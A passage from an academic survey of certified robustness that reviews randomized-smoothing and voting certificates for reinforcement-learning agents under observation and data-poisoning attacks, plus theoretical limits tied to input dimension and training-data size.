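Kumar, Levine and Feizi object that this is far too strict. In Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is travelling away from it, yet one uncertified action at such a moment voids the guarantee. The approach also cannot handle continuous actions, such as the acceleration in Mountain Car, because almost any perturbation changes them slightly.

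Certifying single actions does have an advantage in long episodes. If every action in a 1,000-step episode has a certified radius above b, an attacker limited to perturbations of size b per step cannot change the return at all. Against the same attacker, policy smoothing would have to allow for a total budget of nearly 32b over the episode.

### Bounds on actions and returns in CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both actions and returns. For actions, the agent averages its Q-network's estimates over many noisy copies of the current observation and takes the action with the highest average. The certified radius comes from the formula for image classifiers, with the two highest averages in place of pA and pB. The averages must first be rescaled so that the possible estimates range from 0 to 1.

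This rescaling can make the radius very small. Suppose estimates range from 0 to 10, the two best actions average 6 and 5.5, and σ = 1. The radius is then 0.06. If the same network ranked the best action first on 95% of the noisy copies and the second-best first on the rest, a vote would give a radius of 1.64. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) uses such a vote for this reason. Voting also removes the need to know the estimates' range, which Wu and colleagues had to approximate from a sample of states.

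For the return, CROP offers three bounds against an attacker who can change every observation by up to b. Two of them use the same noisy agent as policy smoothing. One subtracts from the average return the most that it could fall:

b√T × √(2/π) × (highest return − lowest return)/σ.

In the Cartpole example, with b√T = σ, this subtracts 160 from 189 and guarantees a reward of only 29, compared with 152 from policy smoothing. The difference is partly because the constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary.

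The other bound is on percentiles of the return. When b√T = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. The proof treats the perturbations as fixed in advance, but the adaptive lemma gives the same formula, so the bound also holds against an attacker who adapts.

### Searching through the possible episodes

CROP's remaining bound uses the agent that averages over noise at each step, and applies only to environments without randomness. For each state, the defender calculates how large a perturbation the attacker would need before the second-best action became possible, then the third-best, and so on. A search then follows every action that an attacker with limit b could cause, from the starting state and each state reached after it, until the episodes end. The guarantee is the lowest return among these episodes. To certify a larger b,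 the search adds the branches that larger perturbations make possible.

This avoids the main weakness of certifying actions alone, because an action may change as long as the search can follow the consequences. But the number of episodes can grow exponentially. If the attacker can choose among three actions at 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by abandoning branches that cannot lower the minimum and storing results for states the search reaches more than once.

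They applied all of these certificates to agents from nine training methods, in Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a driving simulation. Freeway was much easier to certify than Pong. Freeway agents could tolerate noise with σ up to 1, while suitable values for Pong were between 0.01 and 0.03. On Pong, the search gave a guarantee above zero only with little noise and weak attacks. RadialRL, which trains an agent against worst-case perturbations, had the best certificates on Freeway, and a method that penalizes changes of action had the best on Pong.

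In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular cycle. The agents' actions were hardest to change when a wrong action would do the most harm, such as when the ball was flying towards the paddle. A certificate that weights every step equally does not account for this difference between steps.

Wu and colleagues compared their bounds with the returns measured under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that improves a perturbation in small steps. For the search, the guaranteed and measured returns were identical over a wide range of attack sizes, so the certificate is exact there. Where a gap remains, it may be partly because the attack is weak. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary PGD does little harm to smoothed agents because it ignores their noise. On Freeway, it lowered their own smoothed agent's score from 34 to 32, whereas a version that accounted for the noise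 lowered it to 6.6.

### Other kinds of attack and other goals

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected return directly instead of combining bounds for many target scores. It finds the lowest average return over all distributions of episodes within a given f-divergence of the unattacked one, which is a convex problem with only two unknowns. Its guarantees were higher than those of policy smoothing when the attacker had a large budget, especially on Freeway, but the difference shrank as the noise increased.

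For any distribution of unattacked returns, there is a game in which an attacker can lower the expected return to the policy-smoothing bound. The gain therefore cannot come from a better worst-case argument, and any real improvement must come from how the two methods account for the limited number of sampled episodes.

Mu and colleagues also certify against attackers with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the observations. This adds little with Gaussian noise. The Euclidean length of a set of changes never exceeds the sum of their absolute values, so policy smoothing already covers such an attacker with the same budget.

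An attacker can also change the agent's actions instead of its observations. To defend against this, the agent switches to a different action at random with a small probability at each step. This protects the agent in the same way as random label flips protect a training set, provided that the random choice comes after the attacker's change. But the protection is limited. With two actions and a 10% chance of switching, an agent that succeeds in 95% of episodes could drop to 55% after one changed action and 15% after two, by the exact argument for random flips. In the Cartpole experiments, more frequent switching gave better guarantees.

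Li and colleagues extend this approach to people who care about the spread of returns as well as the average. They replace the expected return with

(1/β) ln E[e^(β × return)],

where a negative β penalizes variation. For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. If β = −0.001, an agent that scores 0 or 200 with equal probability is worth about 95, and one that always scores 100 is worth 100.

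Agents trained with such a penalty generally had higher guarantees than agents trained on the average return, particularly against large attacks. This was true even when the guarantee was for the average return. Too strong a penalty lowered the guarantees again because it made the agents overly cautious. The experiments used Cartpole, a simulated lunar landing, and a task of deciding when to replace an ageing machine.

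Li and colleagues assume that the attack occurs only at the first step. This assumption is harmless when the limit is on the Euclidean length or the sum of absolute changes, because the adaptive lemma covers attacks at later steps. But they state their theory for a family of limits that includes one on the sum of the fourth powers of the changes. Under that limit, an attacker who spreads small changes over 100 steps can achieve a Euclidean length about 3.2 times as large as by changing one number once, and a certificate based only on the first step would not cover this attack.

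### The cost of a noisy policy

Noise makes an agent play worse even when nobody attacks it. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents earned much less reward than unsmoothed ones in normal play and only slightly more, if any, under attack. One reason is that defenders had often added the noise to agents that had never trained with it.

Their remedy for agents with a Q-network is to put a second network in front of it, trained to remove the noise. Hong and colleagues used the same approach for poisoned images. For agents that choose continuous actions, they take the median action over several noisy copies of each observation, during both training and use. Under the strongest attack, the new agents earned on average 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents.

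*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents to have better certificates. An agent's action is harder to change when its Q-network rates the best action well above the second-best, so CAMP adds a penalty whenever this gap is small. The penalty alone made the network overestimate future returns, so CAMP also trains a second Q-network in the ordinary way, and the main network learns to imitate its choices while widening the gap. The certificate comes from policy smoothing, so it remains valid even if this training works badly.

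CAMP's largest gain was on a version of Cartpole in which the agent acts on five observations at once. With σ = 0.4, it doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. In a driving simulation, it also did clearly better than ordinary training with noise, while its gains on Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most environments, for example 30 GPU-hours instead of 15 on Freeway.

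Even for these agents, the smallest gap between the two best actions over 10,000 games of Cartpole was at most 0.0002 in every setting tested. A guarantee that required every action to stay the same would therefore still have failed.

Perturbed observations can reduce performance too much for practical use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Each robot sees only the cells around it, and all four use the same neural network. Without an attack, 95.8% of robots reached their goals, compared with 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack settings.

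Training on attacked observations raised the worst result to 59.2%. Adding a term that rewards a larger certified radius raised it to 77.5%, with 95% success when there was no attack. These figures depend on the attacks Ahmed tried, some of which were weak. A single-step attack caused the original network's worst result, yet 72.5% of robots still succeeded under a ten-step attack of the same size with five random starting points.

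To get a certificate, the robots would have to act on a vote over noisy observations. With σ = 0.1, this reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every network tested. Ahmed therefore recommends using the network without smoothing, so the certificate does not apply to the robots in use. Even with smoothing, the certificate would have guaranteed only single actions, not that the robots reach their goals.

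Training purely for a larger radius hurt performance. One network, trained to imitate a robust one while maximizing its radius, had an average radius of 0.207, close to the maximum of 0.22 that Ahmed could establish with 500 noisy samples. Without smoothing or an attack, only 57.5% of its robots reached their goals, because they entered situations that the robust network had never encountered. Rewarding a larger radius while the robots learned from their own experience avoided this problem, but the average radius was only 0.141.

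## Guarantees for agents trained on poisoned recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded trajectories, step-by-step logs of earlier episodes. Developers use it where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in health care or driving. The recordings often come from outside sources, so an attacker may be able to tamper with them. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou et al. (2025) poisoned 1% of an agent's data set and cut its performance by 90%.

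In this threat model, the trained agent acts in an unaltered environment and observes it correctly. But as with perturbed observations, one changed action can alter the rest of the episode, so a bound on the return has to cover states the clean agent would never have reached.

### A vote at every state

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first practical certificates for agents trained on poisoned recordings, using partition aggregation. The defender splits the trajectories by hash and trains one policy on each piece, and the policies vote on what to do. The attacker may add or remove whole trajectories, and replacing one counts as two changes.

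The simplest voting rule holds a separate vote at each state. Suppose 20 policies control a car, and in some state 12 vote to brake and eight to steer left. Ties go to the action listed first, which is braking. As with classifiers, each changed trajectory can reduce the leader's margin by two. After two changes the vote is at worst a 10–10 tie, so the car still brakes, but three changes can make it steer left. The certificate for this state therefore covers two changes.

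### Votes from recent states

Some states matter much more than others. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and a wrong move just as the ball arrives can lose the round. If the policies disagree at such a moment, a small attack is enough to change the vote. COPA's other two voting rules are meant to protect these states by also counting votes from the states just before them.

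One rule adds up each policy's votes over a fixed window of the last W states and takes the action with the highest total. An attacker who controls a policy can change all W of its votes. If the policy cast x votes for the leading action and y for a rival, changing them can reduce the lead over that rival by x + W − y. The defender sorts these losses from largest to smallest and counts how many can be added together, in that order, without exceeding the lead.

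Wu and colleagues give an example with six policies and two actions. At the current state the vote is tied 3–3 and the first action wins the tie, so a vote on this state alone certifies nothing. Over the last seven states, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. Changing one of the three policies that always chose it can reduce this lead by 14 votes, so the certificate covers two changes.

At each step, the remaining rule chooses the window length with the largest average lead per state. In the same example it picks eight states but certifies only one change, because an attacker can also influence the choice of window. An attacker who controls two policies can give the second action a 5–1 lead at the current state and shrink the first action's lead over eight states to half a vote per state. The rule then switches to a window of one state and chooses the second action.

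### Searching for the worst episode

To bound the return, COPA uses a search like CROP's, but measures the attack by the number of changed trajectories instead of the size of a perturbation. The search starts from the episode without an attack and adds branches as the number of changes grows. The bound for each number of changes is the lowest return found so far. Both searches work only if the actions are discrete and the environment is deterministic.

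The search needs a list of the actions an attacker could force at each state. In the car example, an attacker can force steering left with three changes, but steering right takes eight because it must overtake both other actions. With seven changes, steering right could get seven votes and overtake braking, but steering left would still have eight. Checking against all the other actions keeps the search from following actions the attacker could not force. For the fixed window, the exact calculation is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Wu and colleagues therefore use a set that contains every action the attacker could force but may include some it could not, which can make the bound too low.

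As in CROP, the number of branches can grow exponentially with episode length. A longer episode can also loosen the bound, because the search lets the attacker control a different group of policies at each state. In a real attack, three changed trajectories affect at most three policies, and the same policies are affected throughout the episode.

Wu and colleagues therefore bounded the return over only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Even without an attack, an agent using the simplest vote scored only four points in Freeway and two in Breakout in that time. In Highway, a driving simulation, they could cover the full 30-step episode.

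### What COPA certified

The experiments used three training algorithms. DQN trains an ordinary Q-network, which estimates the average future return, while QR-DQN and C51 estimate the whole distribution of returns and often had better certificates. The table gives results for 50 policies trained with DQN. Returns in the two Atari games cover up to 1,000 steps. Each certificate is the number of trajectory changes that cannot alter an action, averaged over the episode.

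| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of one policy trained on all the data | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Return, vote at each state | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Return, window of four states | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Return, adaptive window | 11.9 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Certificate, vote at each state | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Certificate, window of four states | 17.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Certificate, adaptive window | 16.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

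Counting earlier votes helps only if the right action seldom changes. In Freeway, the player mostly moves forward across a road, so old votes are still useful. In Breakout and Highway, the right action changes often, and the fixed window cut the return by more than half without improving the average certificate.

With 50 policies, no certificate can exceed 25 changes. That is about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway data and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout data. Zhou et al. poisoned 1% of the data in their experiments, which for the Freeway data would be about 1,200 trajectories.

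### Two levels of attack

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differentially private training instead of separate pieces. They distinguish two kinds of attack:

- In a trajectory-level attack, the attacker interferes while someone is recording the data. One false step can affect everything recorded after it, so the limit r counts trajectories, however many of their steps the attacker alters.
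- In a transition-level attack, the attacker edits the finished data set. The limit r then counts transitions, each of which records one state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

Their Freeway data contain two million transitions in 976 trajectories, so one trajectory in the first kind of attack can include about 2,000 false transitions.

Against transition-level attacks, the defender uses DP-SGD with each transition as one training example. Against trajectory-level attacks, the defender draws a random batch of trajectories at each step and trains a separate copy of the network on each trajectory. The defender then clips the total change each trajectory made to its copy's weights, averages the clipped changes and adds noise. This limits a trajectory's influence on the step no matter how many of its transitions are false.

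### From privacy to actions and returns

The defender trains 50 policies with independent noise. The share of training runs that favour a given action in a given state is a probability, so group privacy limits how far r changes to the recordings can move it. An action is safe if its lowest possible share is still larger than the highest possible share of any other action.

The bound on the return starts from the same inequality. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and b, and that training is private with parameters ε and κ for r changes. For any score t, let P be the probability that training on the original data produces a policy whose average return is above t. After an attack, this probability is at least e^(−ε)(P − κ). The expected return, J, is the sum of these probabilities over all scores from 0 to b (formally, an integral). Summing the inequality in the same way shows that the expected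 return after the attack is at least

e^(−ε)(J − bκ).

For example, if b = 20, J = 16, ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.01, the guaranteed return is 9.6. The argument does not rely on the individual steps within an episode, so it also applies to random environments, continuous actions and episodes of any length.

Liu and colleagues derived a second version from Rényi divergences, and its certificates were much larger. On Freeway, with DQN and noise of twice the clipping length, the average action certificate covered 58.7 trajectories, compared with 0.7 for the version with ε and κ.

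### Measured gains over COPA

Liu and colleagues also ran COPA on their own data, split into 50 pieces, with a vote at each state. The table compares COPA with the Rényi version for DQN, at noise levels that gave both defences similar returns without an attack.

| Game | Defence | Return without attack | Average action certificate | Largest action certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 trajectories | 13 |
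| Freeway | Private training | 16.6 | 58.7 trajectories | 66 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 trajectories | 25 |
| Breakout | Private training | 320.8 | 7.6 trajectories | 99 |

With 14 poisoned trajectories on Freeway, COPA certified no actions, while private training certified most of them. In Breakout, the large gain applies to only a few states. The average certificate is 7.6, so at most about one state in 13 can have a certificate as large as 99.

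COPA was at a disadvantage because it had so few trajectories. Each of its Freeway policies learned from about 20, compared with more than 2,400 in the original experiments, where the average certificate was 16.8. The two papers also count replacements differently. Liu and colleagues treat a replaced trajectory as one change, but under the usual privacy accounting it should probably count as two in their paper too.

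For returns, Liu and colleagues report a far larger gain. They certify that the Freeway return falls by less than half when an attacker poisons 7.17% of the trajectories, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages appear to refer to different data sets. In COPA's original data, 0.008% is about ten trajectories, but in the new data it would be less than a tenth of one. The comparison is therefore between roughly 70 trajectories and ten, a factor of seven instead of 900. The returns also differ, because COPA's bound covers only the first 400 steps.

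Private training can also bound the return in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose continuous actions COPA cannot handle. Without an attack, the return was 96.5 with ordinary training and 87.0 with noise of twice the clipping length. The certificate guaranteed a return of at least 48.8 with 200 of the 2,000 trajectories poisoned, and 23.2 with 400. In tests, reversing the sign of every reward in the poisoned trajectories lowered the return to 68.5 and 61.0 respectively. This attack changed only the rewards, so a stronger one might bring the return closer to the guaranteed minimum.

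### Whether the private certificates are too large

Liu and colleagues cite their 2023 work on classifiers to extend the guarantee from one change to many. Saxena and colleagues later found an error in that work. If the new certificates use the same group bound, they overstate the number of changes they cover.

A rough calculation for Freeway supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues set the sampling rate to give batches of 32, which for this kind of training appears to mean 32 trajectories. If an attacker changes 66 of the 976 trajectories, the largest number certified in the table, an average batch contains about two of them. Together they can shift the sum of the updates by two clipping lengths, which is one standard deviation of the noise. At the stated confidence level, even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand a total shift of only about one standard deviation. A single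 training step would therefore reach that limit, and training takes many steps.

Another weakness of the return bound is its allowance for sampling error. Liu and colleagues estimate the expected return from 500 episodes and subtract 8.7% of the highest possible return as the allowance. Their formula assumes 500 independent results, but the episodes came from 50 policies that played ten each. With only 50 independent results, the same formula would subtract 28%.

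### A fixed vote or an average over training

For the same number of poisoned trajectories, COPA gives the stronger guarantee. It applies to the agent the defender will use, and it holds with certainty. Each private action certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, so over an episode of 2,000 states, up to two could be wrong on average.

The private return bound is weaker still, because it covers only the average over all the policies that random training might produce. If it guarantees half the original return, half of the training runs could still produce worthless policies. It also does not cover the return of an agent that acts on the policies' vote. But it applies more widely than COPA, which cannot bound the return over a full game of Freeway or in any environment with randomness.

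Bounds on the return are mainly useful to a developer who has clean data and wants to know how much harm a later attack could do. If the data may already be poisoned, the developer can measure the trained agent's return by letting it play, which both methods require. Normal play might not reveal a backdoor, but neither return bound covers an attacker who adds a trigger to the agent's observations. Action certificates are more useful for suspect data because, like the certificates for classifiers, they hold whether the agent was trained on the clean data or the poisoned data.

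## Whether dimension and data size cap the guarantees

In 2020, three groups of researchers proved that under some threat models randomized smoothing gives weaker guarantees as inputs get larger. A training set is a very large input, so the same theorems might limit certificates against poisoning. The answer depends on how the threat model measures an attack. A standard family of measures is the p-norm, which for a perturbation δ with d entries is

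(|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the ℓp norm is the Euclidean length used in most of the certificates above. As p grows, the largest entry counts for more, and at p = ∞ the norm is the largest change to any pixel. Many researchers measure attacks with the ℓ∞ norm, for example by letting the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

### Guarantees for every pixel

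Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for defences that add noise to each entry independently, from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If the defender knows only the vote probabilities pA and pB, and pA is at least one half, the certified p-norm radius is at most

σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

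For p above 2, this limit shrinks as d grows. At p = ∞ it falls as 1/√d.

The proof uses a base model that looks only at the sum of all d entries. Independent noise values with standard deviation σ partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every entry moves the sum by dε. An ε of about σ/√d therefore moves it by one standard deviation, which is enough to overturn many votes. The p-norm of this attack is εd^(1/p), or about σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Changing the shape of the noise helps little, because the sum of many independent values is close to a bell curve.

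Gaussian noise already comes close to this limit. The defender divides the Euclidean radius of Cohen and colleagues by d^(1/2 − 1/p) to get an ℓp radius. The table shows the result at p = ∞, in brightness levels out of 255, for σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%.

| Images | Values per image | Gaussian certificate | Limit for any independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
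| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

To certify robustness to changes of up to 8 levels per pixel on ImageNet with the same vote, Gaussian noise would need σ of about 9.5, although pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Any independent noise would need σ of at least 5.4.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption that the noise entries are independent. For a certificate to hold for every base model, the noise distribution must overlap heavily with every shifted copy of itself that the attacker can cause. They proved that, for p above 2, this overlap requires the variance of at least 99% of the entries to grow in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p). At p = ∞ the variance grows linearly with d, so the noise hides the image once the image is large enough. But the constant in their bound is small. In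 the ImageNet example, the bound requires a typical noise of only about 0.24 per pixel, so the theorem alone does not rule out some form of dependent noise at that image size.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves the most general result. It covers any noise, including noise whose distribution depends on the input, and requires only that some base model can still tell apart any two inputs at distance 1 or more after the noise is added. For votes that are not too far above 50%, the certified radius is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2, and at most a constant when p is 2 or less. The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and uses a classical result in geometry about how much such a map must distort distances.

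### The Euclidean case

None of these theorems makes the Euclidean radius shrink with dimension when the noise is Gaussian. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) state in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* that it shrinks as 1/√d, citing a 2021 theorem by Wu, Bojchevski, Kuvshinov and Günnemann. But that theorem multiplies 1/√d by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise this radius is about σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ. The curve that Xia and colleagues plot falls because they set σ to 1/√d.

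The per-pixel limits also depend on the choice of σ, because they hold it fixed. Suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a block of four. A model can average each block, which halves the noise, so the defender can double σ without losing accuracy. The Euclidean radius and √d then both double, so the guarantee for each pixel stays the same. Real photographs are less redundant. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, raising σ to 1 already removed much of the accuracy on clean images, so in practice defenders could not raise the noise nearly enough to cancel the effect of dimension.

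The effect of dimension also depends on the type of noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that when noise is drawn uniformly from a cube, the certified radius in the ℓp norm falls as 1/d^(1 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension, so even the Euclidean guarantee (p = 2) shrinks as d grows.

### What "tight" means

A certificate is tight if no larger one follows from the same information. Cohen and colleagues' radius is tight given only pA and pB, but the defender's network may be far more robust than the radius guarantees. The model in Kumar and colleagues' proof classifies images by their total brightness, which no useful network does.

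*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, points out that the limit on how fast a smoothed vote can change depends only on the noise, not on the base model.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from the certification method, not from smoothing itself. They compare the usual certificate with a perfect one, which is the lowest vote share an attack could actually cause for that model. For cone-shaped decision boundaries, the gap between the two widens as the boundary curves more sharply and as the dimension grows. In the extreme case, the model's vote cannot change at all, yet the usual certificate guarantees almost nothing. This case depends on uniform noise, since a Gaussian certificate for a truly unanimous vote has an infinite radius.

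They also looked for this gap in trained networks. They proved that where the usual certificate for uniform noise is exact, the winning class's vote share must fall as the noise widens. On CIFAR-10, that share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificate understates the model's robustness on those images, by an amount the test does not measure.

### A training set as one long input

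RAB adds noise to every training image, so its input has as many entries as the whole data set has pixels. For the MNIST digits 1 and 7, that is 13,007 images of 784 pixels, or about 10.2 million values. Levine and Feizi point out that the largest certificate reported for RAB on this task was a total Euclidean length of 2, and they attribute such small certificates to the dimension theorems. If the attacker spreads that budget evenly, each pixel can change by

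2/√10,197,488 ≈ 0.0006,

which is about a sixth of one brightness level.

The theorems do not strictly explain the figure of 2, because they exempt Gaussian noise with a Euclidean limit. The difficulty is that the certificate stays the same size while the attack grows with the data set. A pattern of length 1 added to 1% of the images has a total length of about 11 in this data set and 36 in one ten times as large. The defender would have to increase σ in proportion to that total length. A very simple learner might tolerate the extra noise, because averaging n noisy images divides the noise by √n, but Rose and Oprea's tests of RAB suggest that neural networks do not.

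The theorem of Kumar and colleagues applies if the threat model limits the change to each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, no independent noise can certify a change of more than about a tenth of a brightness level to each pixel across this training set.

Certificates that count changed examples avoid this dependence on dimension. Partition aggregation keeps each example out of most models, which gives the same protection however many pixels the example has. On the full MNIST data, its median certificate of 509 insertions or deletions covers replacing 254 images with arbitrary ones. Turning 254 images from black to white is a change of Euclidean length 446, more than 200 times RAB's largest certificate, although the two figures come from different tasks. But counting examples guarantees nothing against an attacker who alters every image imperceptibly, because this changes the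 training data of every model.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The amount of data a task requires may set a different ceiling on certificates that count examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed such a ceiling in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Take a test input and its most likely correct label. Let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learner predicts that label with at least a fixed probability, such as 75%. The conjecture is that with N training examples, an attacker who knows the data distribution can reduce any learner to random guessing on this input by inserting or deleting, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The conjecture excludes learners that have the answer built in, such as one that outputs "cat" whatever the training labels are.

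The intuition is that a learner needs n examples to learn the task. If N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average.

In the simplest case that Wang, Levine and Feizi proved, the features are already perfect. Suppose images fall into ten clean clusters, one for each class, with 1,000 training examples per class. The learner only has to find out which label goes with which cluster. Ten random examples include at least one example of a given class, such as cats, 65% of the time, so n is about 10 and N/n is about 1,000.

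Partition aggregation with 1,000 pieces of ten examples each does well here. About 65% of the models have a labelled cat in their training data, and the other models' votes split evenly among the ten labels. "Cat" leads by about 651 votes, which certifies the prediction against up to 325 insertions or deletions.

The attack picks one of the ten labels at random and swaps it with "cat" throughout the training set. The learner then predicts "cat" only if it would have predicted the picked label on clean data. Because the label is picked at random, this happens exactly 10% of the time. The attack relabels 1,800 examples on average, which counts as 3,600 deletions and insertions. The true limit for this task therefore lies between 325 and 3,600, so no defence can beat partition aggregation by more than a factor of about 11.

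Another proved case is pure memorization, where the labels of m different inputs are unrelated. A learner has to see a test input during training to learn its label, so n is proportional to m, and the attacker only has to tamper with the copies of that input.

In the remaining case, each of k classes is a round Gaussian cloud around its centre. Let d be the difference between the test input's distances to its two nearest class centres, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two such clouds whose centres are d apart. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved that an attacker needs to change at most about a fraction Δ/k of the data, and that a learner needs at least about k/Δ examples. The two halves of the argument do not quite match, because a learner needs many more than k/Δ examples for inputs near the boundary between two classes.

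Suppose two classes on a line each have standard deviation 1, and a test point is 0.1 closer to one centre than to the other. Even the best learner needs about n = 180 clean examples to classify the point correctly 75% of the time, so with N = 100,000 training examples, N/n is about 550. A rule that picks the class with the nearer median withstands about 4,000 insertions or deletions. If the point is only 0.01 closer, N/n falls to about 5.5, but the median rule still withstands about 400. The ratio of the median rule's tolerance to N/n therefore rises from about 7 to 73, so no single constant can cover every input. Partition aggregation, which tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/n, would be far from the best defence for such points.

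This fits Mohgaonkar and colleagues' result on the digits 1 and 7, where one strongly regularized model trained on all the data outlasted every ensemble. The conjecture may still hold for inputs that are easy to classify once the learner has enough data.

### Better learners as better defences

Where the conjecture holds, a defender can strengthen the guarantee by finding a learner that needs less data. If partition aggregation splits N training examples into pieces of n, the certificate is roughly N/(2n) times the winning class's lead as a share of the vote. A learner that reaches the same accuracy from half as many examples therefore doubles the certificate.

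Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this with data augmentation, which trains each network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. Augmented networks matched the accuracy of the original ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on traffic signs. The researchers then split the data into more pieces until each network was about as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, the defence tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs.

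Augmentation may not account for the whole gain, because the new networks also trained in much smaller batches and for more passes through their data (600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on traffic signs, compared with 200 for the originals). The source of the gain doesn't matter to a defender, since the certificate is valid however the networks were trained.

The researchers also used the conjecture to look for a more data-efficient learner. On CIFAR-10, an earlier defence based on nearest neighbours had tolerated many more poisoned images than partition aggregation, if low accuracy on clean data was acceptable. If partition aggregation is near-optimal, that defence had to contain a more data-efficient learner. The researchers built one that compares images by hand-designed features and abstains when no training image is close enough. When they used this learner on each piece of the training data,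 partition aggregation became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

### Using more than the vote shares

The theorems on dimension assume that the defender knows only the vote probabilities, so one way around them is to learn more about the base model. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the defender also measures how often the model is right under a second noise distribution, which might be limited to a ball around the image. If the model is right almost everywhere in that ball, this rules out many of the worst-case models that the usual certificate must allow for.

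Li and colleagues proved that using two noise distributions can make the certified radius grow with dimension again. If the model makes no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, and d is large enough, a suitable choice of the two distributions certifies a Euclidean radius of at least 0.02σ√d. That is about 7.8σ for an ImageNet image, compared with at most 3.8σ from an ordinary vote of 100,000 samples. It allows every pixel to change by up to 0.02σ whatever the image size, or 2.6 brightness levels at σ = 0.5.

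For a CIFAR-10 image, the same formula gives 1.1σ, less than the radius from an ordinary 90% vote. The assumption is also hard to verify, because sampling can show that errors in the ball are rare but not that there are none. Double sampling still gave consistently larger radii than the standard method in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Ettedgui and colleagues proved that, with enough noise distributions, the certificate can get arbitrarily close to the perfect one. In their proof, they divide the space around the image into a grid of small cubes and query the model in each. Splitting each of MNIST's 784 pixels into just two intervals already gives about 10²³⁶ cubes. Two noise distributions are enough if the defender knows in advance that the decision boundary is a cone with its tip at a known point, but nobody has such a simple description of a real network's boundary. Ettedgui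 and colleagues did not implement the method.

Other researchers have also used the slope of the smoothed vote, but Li and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal and say it needs many samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a limit on how fast the network's output can change near the input. This gives larger certified radii, but the certificate depends on that limit, which is hard to bound tightly for a deep network.

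Xia and colleagues instead reduce the dimension. Dual smoothing splits an image's pixels between two half-size images in a chequered pattern, adds noise to each, and averages the votes of two classifiers. If both halves give the top class the same probability pA, the certified radius is √2 σΦ⁻¹(pA), or √2 times the usual one. This constant factor does not change how the guarantee scales with dimension. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, since a classifier that sees half the pixels has fewer over which to average out the noise. If neighbouring pixels were exact copies, smoothing the full image with √2 times the noise would work just as well.

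In experiments, dual smoothing raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 2 to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 7 on ImageNet. At a radius of 2, it reached 21% on ImageNet with the simplest training method, compared with zero for ordinary smoothing. But the ordinary models used noise with σ of at most 0.5, which is too little to certify that radius with 100,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues had reached 19% at that radius using ordinary smoothing with more noise.

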